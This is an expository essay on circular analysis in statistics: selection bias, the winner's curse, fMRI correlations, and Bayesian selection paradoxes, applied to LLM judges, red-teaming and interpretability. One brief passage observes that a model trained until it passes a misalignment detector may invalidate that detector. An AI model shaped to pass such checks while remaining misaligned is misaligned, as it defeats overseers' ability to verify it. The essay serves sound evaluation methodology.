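# Why surface checks lose evidential value once they have been used to select candidates

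## What happens when one check both selects and confirms

Circular analysis, which statisticians also call double dipping, is the use of the same data or the same check both to select something and to support a claim about it. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, trace worries about it back to the 1940s and quote the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 1992 called it "a quiet scandal in the statistical community". They say it remains common in neuroscience, genomics and ecology. It also occurs in artificial intelligence, where the check is often a language model or a short program that costs almost nothing to run. Developers can therefore use it to pick the best of thousands of items, and then use it again to report how good those items are.

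The target property is what one wants to know about a candidate, such as whether an answer is correct or a model is safe. It is usually hard to observe, so people rely on a check, which is any measurement they take as a sign of the target property. A surface check measures only how the candidate appears, such as whether a proof reads like a proof. The candidate pool is the set of answers, features, prompts or models from which candidates are selected. Selection keeps the candidates that pass the check or score highest on it. It is selection by resemblance when passing amounts to looking like things that have the target property. Confirmation is the later step of offering evidence that the selected candidates have the property. A problem arises when that evidence is the same pass that got them selected.

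### Three cases

In best-of-n selection, a developer has a language model answer the same question n times and keeps the answer that a judge, usually another language model, scores highest. The pool is the n answers, the target property is correctness, and the check is the judge's score. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) notes that developers also use judges' scores to filter training data and to reward models during training, and that in all these cases the software acts on the score without a person reading it first. A developer who then cites the judge's approval as a sign that the winners are right is reasoning in a circle, because the judge's approval is what made them winners. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measures how far approval exceeds correctness with the judge–truth gap, the share of outputs the judge accepts minus the share that are correct.

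The same problem arises in interpretability research, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do. Researchers study features, which are neurons or learned directions inside the network whose activation may indicate a single concept. To explain a feature, they commonly gather its top-activating examples, the inputs on which it responds most strongly, and ask a language model what those inputs have in common. In one experiment, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) gave the model ten text sequences drawn at random from a feature's top 100 and told it to focus on the common pattern. This case doesn't quite fit the general scheme, because the researchers select passages but need to confirm a claim about the feature, that it responds to the stated concept and to little else. Still, an explanation written from those passages will naturally match them. According to *DECODE*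 (2026), activating examples help a user inspect a pattern but do not test whether the explanation is specific to them. Testing that requires text that does not activate the feature.

Red-teaming means deliberately searching for inputs that make a model misbehave, and red-team filtering means keeping or discarding prompts, replies or models based on the results. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the judge that declares an attack successful from the success criterion it approximates, which might be an expert's ruling on whether a reply broke company policy. Testers want to know whether an attack meets the criterion, but they normally have only the judge's verdict. Sometimes the same judge picks the most harmful-looking of several replies and then decides whether that reply counts as a success. Filtering prompts raises a related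 problem. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a medical safety test for Japanese language models, kept only harmful questions that at least two of five model families had refused, so its developers had to ask whether the final scores favored those families. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test set selected in the opposite direction, built around cases that existing models did not yet handle ideally, and warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic.

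### A pool of 1,000 candidates

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 candidates, of which 100 are good, meaning they have the target property, and 900 are bad. The check passes 90 percent of the good candidates and 10 percent of the bad ones (its false-positive rate). So 90 good candidates and 90 bad ones pass, and a candidate that passes has a 50 percent chance of being good.

Bayes' rule gets there in one multiplication:

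odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a result is if the candidate is good than if it is bad. For a pass, it is 0.9 divided by 0.1, which is 9. The odds of good to bad started at 100 to 900, or 1 to 9, so a pass raises them to 1 to 1. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, uses the same figures for an imaginary test of whether a newly trained AI is aligned, meaning that it has the aims its developers intended.

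The 50 percent figure depends on both the check and the pool. With the same check, a candidate that passed would have had a 90 percent chance of being good if half the pool had been good, and about an 8 percent chance if only one candidate in a hundred had been.

Suppose someone runs the same check again to confirm that the 180 selected candidates are good. If the check is deterministic, so that the same candidate always gets the same result, all 180 pass again, including the 90 bad ones. Each selected candidate was certain to pass again whether it was good or bad, so the likelihood ratio of the repeat pass is 1 and the odds that the candidate is good don't change.

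Suppose instead that the confirming check is a different one with the same two rates. Suppose also that within each group, good and bad, passing one check doesn't change a candidate's chance of passing the other. The second check then passes 81 of the 90 good candidates and 9 of the 90 bad ones, so 90 percent of those that remain are good.

| Stage | Good | Bad | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 100 | 900 | 10% |
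| After the selecting check | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| After the same check again | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| After an independent check instead | 81 | 9 | 90% |

The independent check has a price, since it throws away nine good candidates. But it also throws away 81 bad ones, and the repeat of the selecting check could not have thrown away anything. A result that was bound to come out the same way for good and bad candidates carries no information about which is which. (Most real pairs of checks sit somewhere between these two extremes, partly sharing their errors.)

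Double dipping uses the wrong likelihood ratio in the second application of Bayes' rule. The correct ratio is the probability that a good candidate that passed the first check also passes the second, divided by the same probability for a bad candidate. This ratio is 9 for the independent check and 1 for the repeated one. Anyone who multiplies by 9 again after repeating the check will get odds of 9 to 1 and expect 162 of the 180 candidates to be good, when only 90 are.

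The pass rate misleads in a similar way. In the whole pool, 18 percent of candidates pass the check and 10 percent are good, so the judge–truth gap is 8 percentage points. Among the selected candidates, 100 percent pass and 50 percent are good, so the gap is 50 points, even though neither the check nor any candidate has changed. The selected group does have five times the pool's share of good candidates, but reporting its perfect pass rate would suggest that far more than half of them are good.

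### What the repeat does not undo

Passing the check is still evidence that a candidate is good, even after the check has been used for selection. The pass raised the probability for each of the 180 selected candidates from 10 to 50 percent, and selecting them doesn't lower it again. By comparison, only 10 of the 820 candidates that failed are good, a little over 1 percent. Counting the same pass a second time, as confirmation, adds no evidence, so the probability stays at 50 percent.

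The second check can also use the same candidates as the first. In the example, the independent check examined the same 180 candidates that the selecting check had picked, and it was highly informative. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) makes this point about data in general, arguing that a researcher may use one test result to form a hypothesis and then test that hypothesis on the same data, provided the second result is independent of the first. On this account, the reasoning is circular only when the same result both motivates the hypothesis and counts as additional support for it. It is harder to say whether most practical cases of reuse meet the independence condition, because results that look separate are often not independent.

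### Random and systematic error

The example depended on the check being deterministic. Real checks often give different results on different runs, and whether repeating one adds any evidence depends on the kind of error it makes.

The JCGM, the international committee behind the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the part of a measurement's error that varies unpredictably across repeats. Its expected value is generally taken to be zero, so averaging many repeats tends to cancel it. The JCGM defines systematic error as the part that stays constant or varies predictably. Averaging does not remove this part, and a correction can compensate for it only if someone knows it is there.

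These definitions suit a scale or a thermometer better than a check that returns "pass" or "fail". IUPAC's chemistry reference entry on *systematic examination error* gives an example for results that are categories. The true category is B. One set of 29 examinations gives B 8 times, C 9 times, D 8 times and E 4 times; another set gives B 16 times, C 9 times and E 4 times. The wrong answers C and E make up the systematic error because they appear in both sets, while D appears only in the first.

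The value of running the same check again depends on why the 90 bad candidates passed. If each passed by luck, with a fresh 10 percent chance on every run, and each good candidate has a fresh 90 percent chance, then a second run is as useful as an independent check and leaves 81 good candidates and 9 bad ones. A language model used as a judge may have some error of this kind, since its verdicts vary from run to run. If the 90 passed because of something lasting, such as a confident tone that the judge always rewards, they will pass every time. Both causes may also be present. If 45 of the 90 always pass, the other 45 were lucky, and the 90 good candidates keep passing, then repeated runs will soon remove the lucky ones and raise the share of good candidates from 50 percent to two thirds (90 out of 135), but no further.

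*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman et al., 2026) works out this division for benchmarks scored by AI judges. It splits the variance of a benchmark score into random noise, which shrinks with more questions, more answers per question or more judgments, and a term for the bias of individual judges, which depends only on how many judges from the panel take part. With one judge from a panel of five, that term equals the full variance among the five judges' biases, however many questions the benchmark contains, and with all five it drops to zero. On a general conversation benchmark, it made up more than 94 percent of the variance when a single judge scored one answer per question. Even with the full panel, the model can't detect a bias that all the judges share, because it measures each judge's bias against the panel's average. If all five judges favor a confident tone, for example, that preference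 is part of the average and isn't counted as bias.

When a selector keeps the candidate with the highest score, random error also tends to make that score exceed the candidate's true quality, because the top scorer probably had some luck in its measurement. This effect, called the winner's curse, requires only noise and a choice of the maximum, not a flaw in the check. *The random analyst* (2026) explains that the data are used twice, first to choose the winning analysis and then to compute its result, so favorable fluctuations carry over from the selection into the conclusion. Using independent data for the final evaluation keeps those fluctuations out, but does not by itself remove systematic error. A judge that rewards confident wrong answers will also reward them in a new batch, so an impressive result on new data can reflect the same mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues make the same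 distinction in red-teaming between reliability, which concerns sampling variation, and validity, which concerns bias and systematic mismeasurement, and they focus mainly on validity.

### Where the disagreement lies

People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what selection does to evidence. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, argue that selecting among noisy measurements distorts the results for whatever is selected, and they ask for independent data, or a test statistic that is independent of the selection, before anyone relies on those results. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, examines an opposing Bayesian argument by the statistician Philip Dawid that once an analyst has conditioned on all the data, the conclusion about a quantity is the same whether the analyst chose that quantity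 in advance or because it stood out. The Alignment Forum post on misalignment detectors emphasizes how the candidates came to pass the check. The 1,000 candidates above existed before anyone applied it, but if a training process adjusts a model until it passes, the 10 percent false-positive rate may no longer hold. In any particular case, the views differ over whether the first reading is inflated, whether anything shaped the candidates to pass, and whether the confirming check shares the selecting check's errors.

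## The case for demanding fresh evidence after selection

On one strict view, data used in choosing a candidate or a hypothesis cannot also support a claim about it, so the claim has to wait for new data. Psychologists who designed personality and aptitude tests had experimental grounds for this rule by 1950.

### Scoring keys that worked only once

In 1948 the psychologist Albert Kurtz reported a trial of the Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in inkblots, as a way to choose sales managers for life insurance companies. Kurtz had the test records of 80 managers, of whom their employers considered 42 very satisfactory and 38 unsatisfactory. A Rorschach expert studied the records and listed 32 signs, or features of the responses, that occurred more often in one group than in the other. Sixteen counted for a manager and sixteen against. This scoring key put 79 of the 80 managers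 in the right group. Kurtz then tried it on 41 other managers, 21 satisfactory and 20 not, and the correlation between their scores and their employers' ratings was 0.02. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 is none.)

The first result was circular because the expert had picked the signs that separated those same 80 people. Still, the inkblots might have held a little information that the key failed to capture. In 1950 Edward Cureton removed that doubt by using data that could contain no information. The paper, "Validity, Reliability and Baloney", concerns 29 students in a psychology course, some with average grades of B or better and some below. For each student, Cureton shook up 85 numbered tags and threw them on a table. If a tag landed number side up, he counted it as a certain response by that student to a test item. He then kept the 24 tags that best separated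 the stronger students from the weaker ones, scoring 9 of them as plus one and 15 as minus one. The students' total scores correlated 0.82 with their grades, a much higher figure than many real selection tests achieve. Cureton advised against interpreting validity figures obtained this way even "with caution", because the only correct interpretation was "baloney".

The tossed tags did so well because Cureton combined many weak chance correlations. In a group of 29, the correlation between a random tag and the grades typically strays about 0.19 from zero, and the 24 tags out of 85 that stray furthest will average about 0.3. Cureton scored each of those 24 in whichever direction happened to match the grades, then added them up. If 24 items each correlate 0.3 with the grades and are otherwise unrelated, their total correlates about 0.84 with the grades, close to what Cureton got. An analyst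 who inspects the items one at a time, and finds each only modestly related to the outcome, could easily miss how strongly their total correlates with it.

### How far the best of 16 falls back

The winner's curse is the same effect with a single winner, and pure noise shows its full size. Take 16 candidates of exactly equal quality and measure each once, with errors that follow a bell curve. Set the average score at 0 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, at 1. Any of the 16 can come out on top, and the other 15 must then score below it, so

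expected highest score = ∫ x · 16 · φ(x) · Φ(x)^15 dx ≈ 1.77

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the chance that one score falls below x. On average, then, the winner scores 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Its expected score on a second measurement is 0, because it was never better than the others. It will beat its own winning score only once in 17 tries, since the new score is just a seventeenth draw from the same curve and each of the 17 is equally likely to be the highest.

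The larger the pool, the more the winner's score overstates its quality. The best of 4 equal candidates scores about 1.03 on average, the best of 100 about 2.51 and the best of 1,000 about 3.24. Significance tests that aren't corrected for the search mislead in the same way. A single average candidate has a 5 percent chance of scoring above 1.64, but the best of 16 has a 56 percent chance.

Usually the candidates do differ, so the winner keeps part of its lead. If half the variance in scores reflects real differences, also following a bell curve, the best of 16 still scores 1.77 on average but falls back only to about 0.88 in a second round. If 70 percent does, it falls back to about 1.24. The simplest argument for collecting a second round of scores is that it shows which of these situations the analyst is in, which one round alone can't do.

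Splitting a group has the same effect as picking a winner from it. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a study in which researchers find no overall change in the firing rate of a population of neurons after a treatment. They then sort the neurons by their activity before the treatment, and those that started low appear to fire faster in response. But neurons whose first reading was low partly by chance will tend to read higher the second time even without treatment.

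### Circular analysis in brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. A single scan contains between 40,000 and 500,000 voxels, according to *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009). Researchers therefore pick a region of interest and report what happens inside it, often using the same data to define the region and to obtain the result.

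Kriegeskorte and colleagues used a simulation to show how testing an effect on the same data used for selection can produce a false result. *Selection among noisy data*, a page from the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, describes the steps. The simulated brain contains a region of 100 voxels that responds equally in conditions A and B and not at all in C and D. A researcher searches for voxels that respond more in A than in D, correcting for the number of voxels tested. The search finds a cluster in roughly the right place, but noise has excluded some voxels that truly respond and included some that don't. The researcher then averages the responses inside the cluster, using the same data. Although the true responses to A and B are equal, A exceeds B at p < 0.01, which would normally mean that a gap this large arises less than 1 percent of the time when the two are equal. When the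 researcher defines the region from independent data, the gap disappears.

The search in this example was careful, and it found something real. But voxels were selected partly because of favorable noise in condition A, while their noise in condition B had no influence on selection. This biased the comparison between A and B, even though nobody had used that comparison to select voxels. That is a good reason to doubt that a sound selection procedure makes later results safe.

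Kriegeskorte and colleagues also reviewed the 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found at least one analysis of this kind in 57 of them (42 percent). Some of those papers' conclusions may well have been right, since the review counted only how many papers used the practice. A related habit seems to have lasted much longer. In *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, Rubinov (2023) estimates that analyses that inadvertently present existing knowledge as new discovery affected more than three thousand network neuroscience studies over a decade.

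Vul and colleagues came to the problem from the results, which looked too good. One study of 13 people had reported a correlation of 0.88 between distress at social rejection and activity in one part of the brain. Another had reported 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and the response to angry speech. Measurement error should make such figures rare, because it weakens any correlation:

expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

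A measure's reliability is how closely its results agree when someone repeats it. Vul and colleagues put reliability at no more than about 0.8 for personality scales and 0.7 for voxels. Even if brain activity and personality matched perfectly, the expected correlation between the measurements would be the square root of 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.75 (they give 0.74).

They collected 55 articles with 274 significant correlations, many of them above this ceiling, and asked the researchers how they had computed them. Researchers replied for 53 of the articles. In 28 of those, the researchers had computed a separate correlation for every voxel, kept the voxels where it was high, and reported the average or peak correlation for those voxels. Every study that used brain activity to choose its voxels had used the same data to measure the correlation.

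### Finding an effect and measuring it

The article drew several published replies, but nobody defended the size of the correlations. Lazar, in *Discussion of “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion”* (2009), called the problem a type of selection bias that was neither new nor unique to fMRI. Nichols and Poline, in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”* (2009), thought the argument was overstated and objected that it cast suspicion on sound methods of inference. Lieberman and colleagues offered the most substantial defense in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009). They argued that a whole-brain analysis is a single valid step that identifies where a reliable correlation exists. In their view, the correlation figures and scatterplots that follow only describe what that step found, so they involve no second inference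 that could be circular.

This defense is right about detection. If a researcher tests 100,000 voxels and accepts only those with p below 0.0000005 (0.05 divided by 100,000), the chance of even one false alarm in the whole brain is at most 5 percent. The voxels that pass support the claim that a correlation exists there, and the researcher has used the data only once to show it. Vul and colleagues accept this but object to the reported strength of the correlation. The defense is weaker on this point, because researchers had not treated the figures as mere description. Their *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies of emotion”* (2009) cites a paper, co-written by Lieberman, which reports that brain activity explained 74 percent of the variation in one trait, compared with 16 percent for a questionnaire. The 74 percent figure came from voxels chosen for their high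 correlation, while the questionnaire figure involved no such selection.

The size of the inflation is harder to settle. Vul and colleagues knew of only one reanalysis with independent data, in which a correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56, reducing the share of variation explained from 66 percent to 31 percent. One case is weak evidence about the rest. Of the 78 correlations above their ceiling, 66 came from the circular method, but 12 did not. Lieberman and colleagues suggested that the independent correlations were too low, since choosing voxels on other grounds might favor those that vary little between people. Vul and colleagues tested this by comparing independent studies that chose regions by anatomy, where the effect could not arise, with those that chose by activity. They found no difference of the predicted size.

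Another critic, Tal Yarkoni, blamed small samples. He had a point, because large correlations came disproportionately from small studies whether or not the analysis was circular. With 10 people and no real relationship, about 27 in 10,000 voxels will show a correlation above 0.8 by chance. With 18 people, the average sample size in the survey, the rate falls to about 0.3 in 10,000. But Vul and colleagues point out that the studies reporting correlations of 0.8 had 12 people on average and never more than 16. The two causes combine because a small sample spreads the correlations widely and the search then selects the largest ones.

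Researchers who don't correct for the number of tests can't even reliably tell whether an effect exists. In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. At an uncorrected threshold of p < 0.001, 16 of 8,064 voxels appeared to respond to the photographs. Chance alone would produce about eight such voxels, and none remained after standard corrections. A stricter threshold can prevent this kind of false detection using the original data, but it doesn't correct an inflated estimate. It tends to make the inflation worse, because weak effects can then pass only with a great deal of luck.

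### Severity and use-novelty

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has tried to say in general terms what goes wrong in these cases. Under her severity requirement, data support a claim only if they agree with it and the test would very probably have given a less favorable result had the claim been false. The test includes everything the researcher did to get the result, including the search. Cureton's tags agree with the claim that the scoring key predicts grades. But someone free to choose 24 tags out of 85, and to score each in whichever direction fits, will almost always find a key that agrees that well even if the tags can't predict grades, so the agreement is no evidence for the claim.

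Under John Worrall's criterion of use-novelty, evidence supports a theory only if nobody used it to build the theory. The evidence can be old. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory could explain. On this view, Einstein's derivation of that figure in 1915 counted strongly for general relativity because nothing in the theory had been adjusted to produce it. By the same criterion, fossils gave no support to Philip Gosse's nineteenth-century proposal that God created the rocks with the fossils already inside. Gosse had written the fossils into the theory, and whatever geologists dug up would have fitted it equally well.

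The two criteria agree about Kurtz and Cureton. They come apart where reused data do seem to support a claim, and the plainest example is one that Mayo herself has used. A teacher adds up the test scores of everyone in a class, divides, and concludes that the class average is, say, 71. The teacher used the scores to form the hypothesis and has no other evidence for it. Yet it would be absurd to ask for fresh scores. Use-novelty, taken literally, rules this evidence out. Severity lets it in, because if the average were not 71 the calculation would not have given 71. (A claim about next year's class would be another matter.)

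Worrall has an answer for a large group of such cases. A physicist can calculate the wavelength of a beam of light from the spacing of the bright and dark bands in a two-slit experiment. If one already accepts that light is a wave, the bands support that value for the wavelength. They don't support the wave theory itself, because any spacing would have given some wavelength. Kurtz's managers can be seen the same way. If one already knew that some combination of inkblot signs predicted success in selling insurance, the 80 records would be a reason to prefer the expert's key to another. But the insurance companies needed to know whether any combination did, and the records had no bearing on that question once the expert had fitted the key to them.

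Severity also covers searches that are properly corrected. If someone claims that the winner among the 16 candidates is truly above average, a winning score of 1.7 doesn't support the claim, because the best of 16 average candidates would usually score at least that high. A score above 2.73 does support it, because 16 average candidates would produce one less than 5 percent of the time. This test requires no second measurement, since it compares the winning score with the winning scores expected if every candidate were average. But the score is still too high as an estimate of the winner's quality, so estimating that quality requires new data.

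Some searches don't need even this correction. In her blog post *Always the last place you look!*, Mayo distinguishes looking for a known object, or explaining a known effect, from searching for an effect that may not exist. Someone who finds their lost keys in the tenth room has no reason to doubt the find because they searched nine other rooms first. The keys had to be somewhere, and searching a room without them would not have turned them up. A physicist searching for a new particle does have to take the search into account, because random fluctuations can look like a particle, and the chance of finding such a fluctuation grows with the number of places searched.

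These examples count against the strict rule as a statement about evidence. Reuse is harmless when the procedure couldn't easily have gone wrong, and often correctable when its error rate is known. (A Bayesian would say that results the procedure might have given, but didn't, are irrelevant.) The rule works better as practical advice, because judging severity requires an account of everything the researchers tried, which they often can't provide. The Rorschach expert left no list of the signs that had seemed unpromising. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate for months between plotting their data and running preliminary tests, until they can't remember which came first. One early paper in that literature reported choosing its time windows after looking at the brain waves, but such candor is unusual. If no one knows how wide the search was,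 no one can correct for it, and the obvious solution is to collect new data.

### From dead fish to neural networks

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability research has the same weakness. As the counterpart to the dead salmon, they used BERT, an early language model, with random weights, so it had learned nothing. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and recorded the activations in each layer. Some components of those activations correlated with whether the review was positive or negative, at p < 0.05 without correction. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the activations, and it identified the reviewer's opinion better than chance.

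The correlations have the same flaw as the salmon result, and the usual correction should remove them. The probe is a harder case because its result had already survived the kind of fresh data on which Kurtz's key failed. Méloux and colleagues measured its accuracy by cross-validation, training it on some of the sentences and scoring it on others. The probe probably succeeds because the words of a review carry information about the reviewer's opinion, and some of that information survives the random layers. Its accuracy is therefore real, but it isn't evidence that the network has inferred anything.

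Their remedy is to change the comparison. They run the same analysis on the trained network and on many randomized copies, and calculate

p = (1 + number of randomized copies that score at least as high) / (1 + number of copies)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or just under 0.01. Méloux and colleagues tried this on trained BERT with 1,000 review sentences. Every layer did far better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than the randomized copies. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. A third experiment shows that the test can be passed. The probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations that their names produced in Pythia-160M, another small language model. The copies kept the trained word representations and randomized only the layers above them.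 In the final layers, the trained model outperformed the copies by about 25 standard deviations. The test measures what training has added to what was already present in the input, so Méloux and colleagues don't conclude that the layers that failed hold no information about opinion or grammar.

Even this leaves what they consider a deeper problem, that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. In their small example, an input X is either 0 or 1, two internal units, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. One researcher reports that the network works through A and shows that the output stays correct with B switched off. Another reports that it works through B, with equally good evidence. New inputs can't decide between the two explanations, because both are right about every input. Forcing A to 1 while X is 0 rules out the second explanation,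 because the output becomes 1, which could not happen if only B mattered. Forcing B to 1 rules out the first in the same way. The example is easy because its designers knew where the two pathways were. In a large network, where a pathway may matter only in some contexts, finding interventions that separate rival explanations is still an open problem.

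## The Bayesian case that selection need not weaken evidence

In 1994 Philip Dawid argued that, for a Bayesian, selection does not weaken the evidence in the data. People who ask for fresh data after selection usually assume that it does. A Bayesian starts with a prior distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of an unknown quantity, and uses Bayes' rule to update it to a posterior distribution once the data are in. If the data already show that one candidate outscored the rest, singling out that candidate gives the analyst no new information about it. Likewise, in the pool of 1,000 candidates, selecting a candidate that had passed did not change its 50 percent chance of being good.

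This creates a paradox, because it seems to allow an analysis that everyone rejects. A frequentist, who judges a method by how often it would err over many repetitions, has to correct for selection. Yet under some common priors, the Bayesian answer is almost the same as the frequentist's uncorrected one. Rasines and Young (2020), in *Bayesian Selective Inference*, ask why the same result should be wrong for a frequentist but right for a Bayesian. Dawid's answer was that a Bayesian analysis doesn't make the result right. If the uncorrected figure is unreasonable, the fault lies with the prior that reproduces it, not with Bayes' rule.

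### Why the best of 16 keeps half its score

Suppose each candidate has a true quality q and a check adds a random error e. The two are independent, and both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The analyst sees only the score, s = q + e. Since q and e have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, neither can be expected to make up more of a given score than the other, so

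expected q given s = s/2

Bayes' rule gives the same result in more steps. The prior for q is proportional to exp(−q²/2), and the probability of the score s given q is proportional to exp(−(s − q)²/2). For a fixed s, their product is proportional to exp(−(q − s/2)²), a bell curve centered on s/2 with variance 1/2.

Now take 16 candidates. Their scores have variance 2, so the highest averages 1.77 × √2, or about 2.50, and its expected quality is 1.25. The other 1.25 is luck. A candidate drawn at random that scored 2.50 would also have an expected quality of 1.25, because the other 15 scores depend on qualities and errors that are independent of the winner's. Selection changes how often such a score occurs. The best of 16 reaches 2.50 nearly half the time, compared with about 4 percent of the time for a random draw.

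Senn checked this with simulated drug compounds whose measurements had an error variance of 4. With error variance v, the rule becomes s/(1 + v), so expected quality should rise by 0.2 for each extra point of score. Senn simulated groups of ten, took a random compound from each of 500 groups and the top scorer from each of another 500, and fitted a line to each set. The slopes were 0.19 for the random compounds and 0.20 for the top scorers.

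### The optimizer's curse

If this is right, the winner's curse comes from treating the score as if it were the quality. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) takes roughly this position, writing for analysts who estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler propose putting a prior on the true values and shrinking the estimates accordingly, which they call "disciplined skepticism".

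The size of the disappointment depends on how much the options' true values differ. With three equally good options and estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, the winning estimate is 0.85 too high on average. If the true values are spaced one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best option 73 percent of the time, and the winning estimate is still 0.54 too high on average. At a spacing of three standard deviations, the average excess falls to 0.07. The original paper gave only 0.22 for the spacing of one. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction traced the mistake to an error in their simulation and showed that the curse fades much more slowly than they had first reported.

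The analyst may still have chosen well. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes the curse as an over-optimistic estimate of what the decision is worth. In the example with 16 candidates, halving every score leaves their order unchanged, so the top scorer is still the best choice. But the top scorer may not be the best choice when some scores are noisier than others. A candidate that scores 3 on a check with error variance 4 has an expected quality of 0.6, while one that scores 1.5 on a check with error variance 0.25 has an expected quality of 1.2. An analyst who doesn't shrink these scores picks the wrong candidate and overrates it.

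### Whether the losers matter

It is still odd that the losing scores have no bearing on the winner. In a later blog post, *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, Senn (2013) explains this by how much information the prior already contains. Anyone who says that qualities follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 is claiming as much knowledge as they would get from measuring thousands of treatments, each with an enormous sample. Nine more noisy measurements add very little to that. Dawid had complained of an "unreasonable determinism" in such priors because they treat the make-up of the whole population as settled before the experiment starts.

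Senn's 2008 paper relaxes the assumption. Drug compounds often come in classes that share a chemical structure, and the average quality of a class may be unknown. Suppose the error variance is 0.5, the top compound in a class of 100 scores 3, and the other 99 average 1. An analyst who ignores the class estimates the top compound's quality as 3/1.5, or 2. Under Senn's formula, the other compounds' scores can lower or raise that estimate, depending on how much of the prior variance lies between compounds of the same class. The estimate is about 1.0 if none does, meaning that all compounds in a class are equally good, about 1.7 if a quarter does, 2.0 if half does, and 2.2 if three quarters does.

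Even here, only the other compounds' scores matter, and knowing that this compound came first adds no further information. But Senn found the result a little disturbing. Someone estimating the quality of a single compound can ignore how the variance divides between and within classes, but that division may determine the estimate once the experiment includes a second compound.

### Sixteen candidates or sixteen tries

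Dawid's result applies to the best of several candidates but not to the best of several readings of the same candidate, an exception Senn calls the "sting in the tail". If an experimenter takes 200 measurements of one treatment, splits them at random into ten sets of 20 and reports only the highest average, a Bayesian must allow for that selection as much as anyone else.

Suppose again that quality and error both have variance 1 and that the reported score is 2.50. If that score is the highest among 16 candidates, the expected quality is 1.25. If it is the highest of 16 readings of one candidate, the expected quality is only about 0.58, because the error is now the largest of 16 errors added to the same q. The first case arises when a language model judge scores 16 different answers once each, and the second when it scores one answer 16 times and the developer keeps the top score.

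Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, found a similar difference using a pass mark. With the same two variances, an analyst estimates a student's ability only if the test score is above 0. If each score comes from a newly drawn student, a score of 1 implies an expected ability of 0.5, as usual. If instead one student's ability stays fixed and the test is repeated until a score above 0 reaches the analyst, a score of 1 implies only about 0.1. The estimates differ because weak students are mostly screened out in the first case, which makes passing itself a sign of ability, while in the second even a weak student eventually passes.

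Yekutieli concludes that Dawid tacitly assumed the first case. That seems fair, although a narrower form of Dawid's reasoning still holds, since a Bayesian who describes the second process correctly gets the correct answer from Bayes' rule. But a description of the real selection process isn't always available. Rasines and Young doubt that one can always say which case applies, and they recommend correcting for selection in both.

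### When the highest reading is the better one

Selection can make a reading more informative if the person using it knows how it was selected. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) studies a researcher who takes k readings of one unknown quantity and shows only the highest to an evaluator, who must decide whether to accept, say, a new treatment. The paper examines whether the evaluator would do better with one reading chosen at random.

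With bell-curve errors, the highest reading is better. The largest of 16 such errors averages 1.77, and an evaluator who knows that k is 16 can subtract this. What remains has a standard deviation of only about 0.54, compared with 1 for a single random error, because the largest of 16 draws varies less from one batch to the next than a single draw does. (Averaging all 16 readings would bring it down to 0.25, so the evaluator would still rather see everything.)

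Di Tillio and colleagues prove that the effect of selection depends on the shape of the error distribution. Let F(x) be the chance that an error falls below x. A larger k makes the highest reading more informative if and only if log(−log F(x)) is a concave function of x, meaning its graph never bends upward. It makes the reading less informative if and only if the graph never bends downward. The graph is a straight line for just one family of distributions, the Gumbel, whose standard form is F(x) = exp(−exp(−x)). The largest of k errors has distribution F(x)^k, which in this case is the original curve moved to the right by log k. The evaluator can subtract log k, so the highest reading is as informative as a single random reading.

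Selection therefore helps when the errors have a thinner upper tail than the Gumbel and a thicker lower one, as bell-curve errors do. It hurts with exponential errors, which are never negative and mostly lie just above zero. The highest of 16 readings with such errors is well above the true value, and its error has a standard deviation of about 1.26, compared with 1 for a random reading.

To see how much the evaluator's knowledge helps, suppose a candidate is equally likely to have quality 0 (bad) or 2 (good), and errors follow a bell curve with variance 1. Suppose also that accepting a bad candidate is as serious a mistake as rejecting a good one. The best cutoff for a random reading is then 1.

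| Reading shown | Evaluator's cutoff | Bad candidates accepted | Good candidates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at random | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| Highest of 2, evaluator unaware | 1 | 29% | 3% |
| Highest of 16, evaluator unaware | 1 | 94% | 0% |
| Highest of 16, evaluator aware | 2.79 | 4% | 2% |

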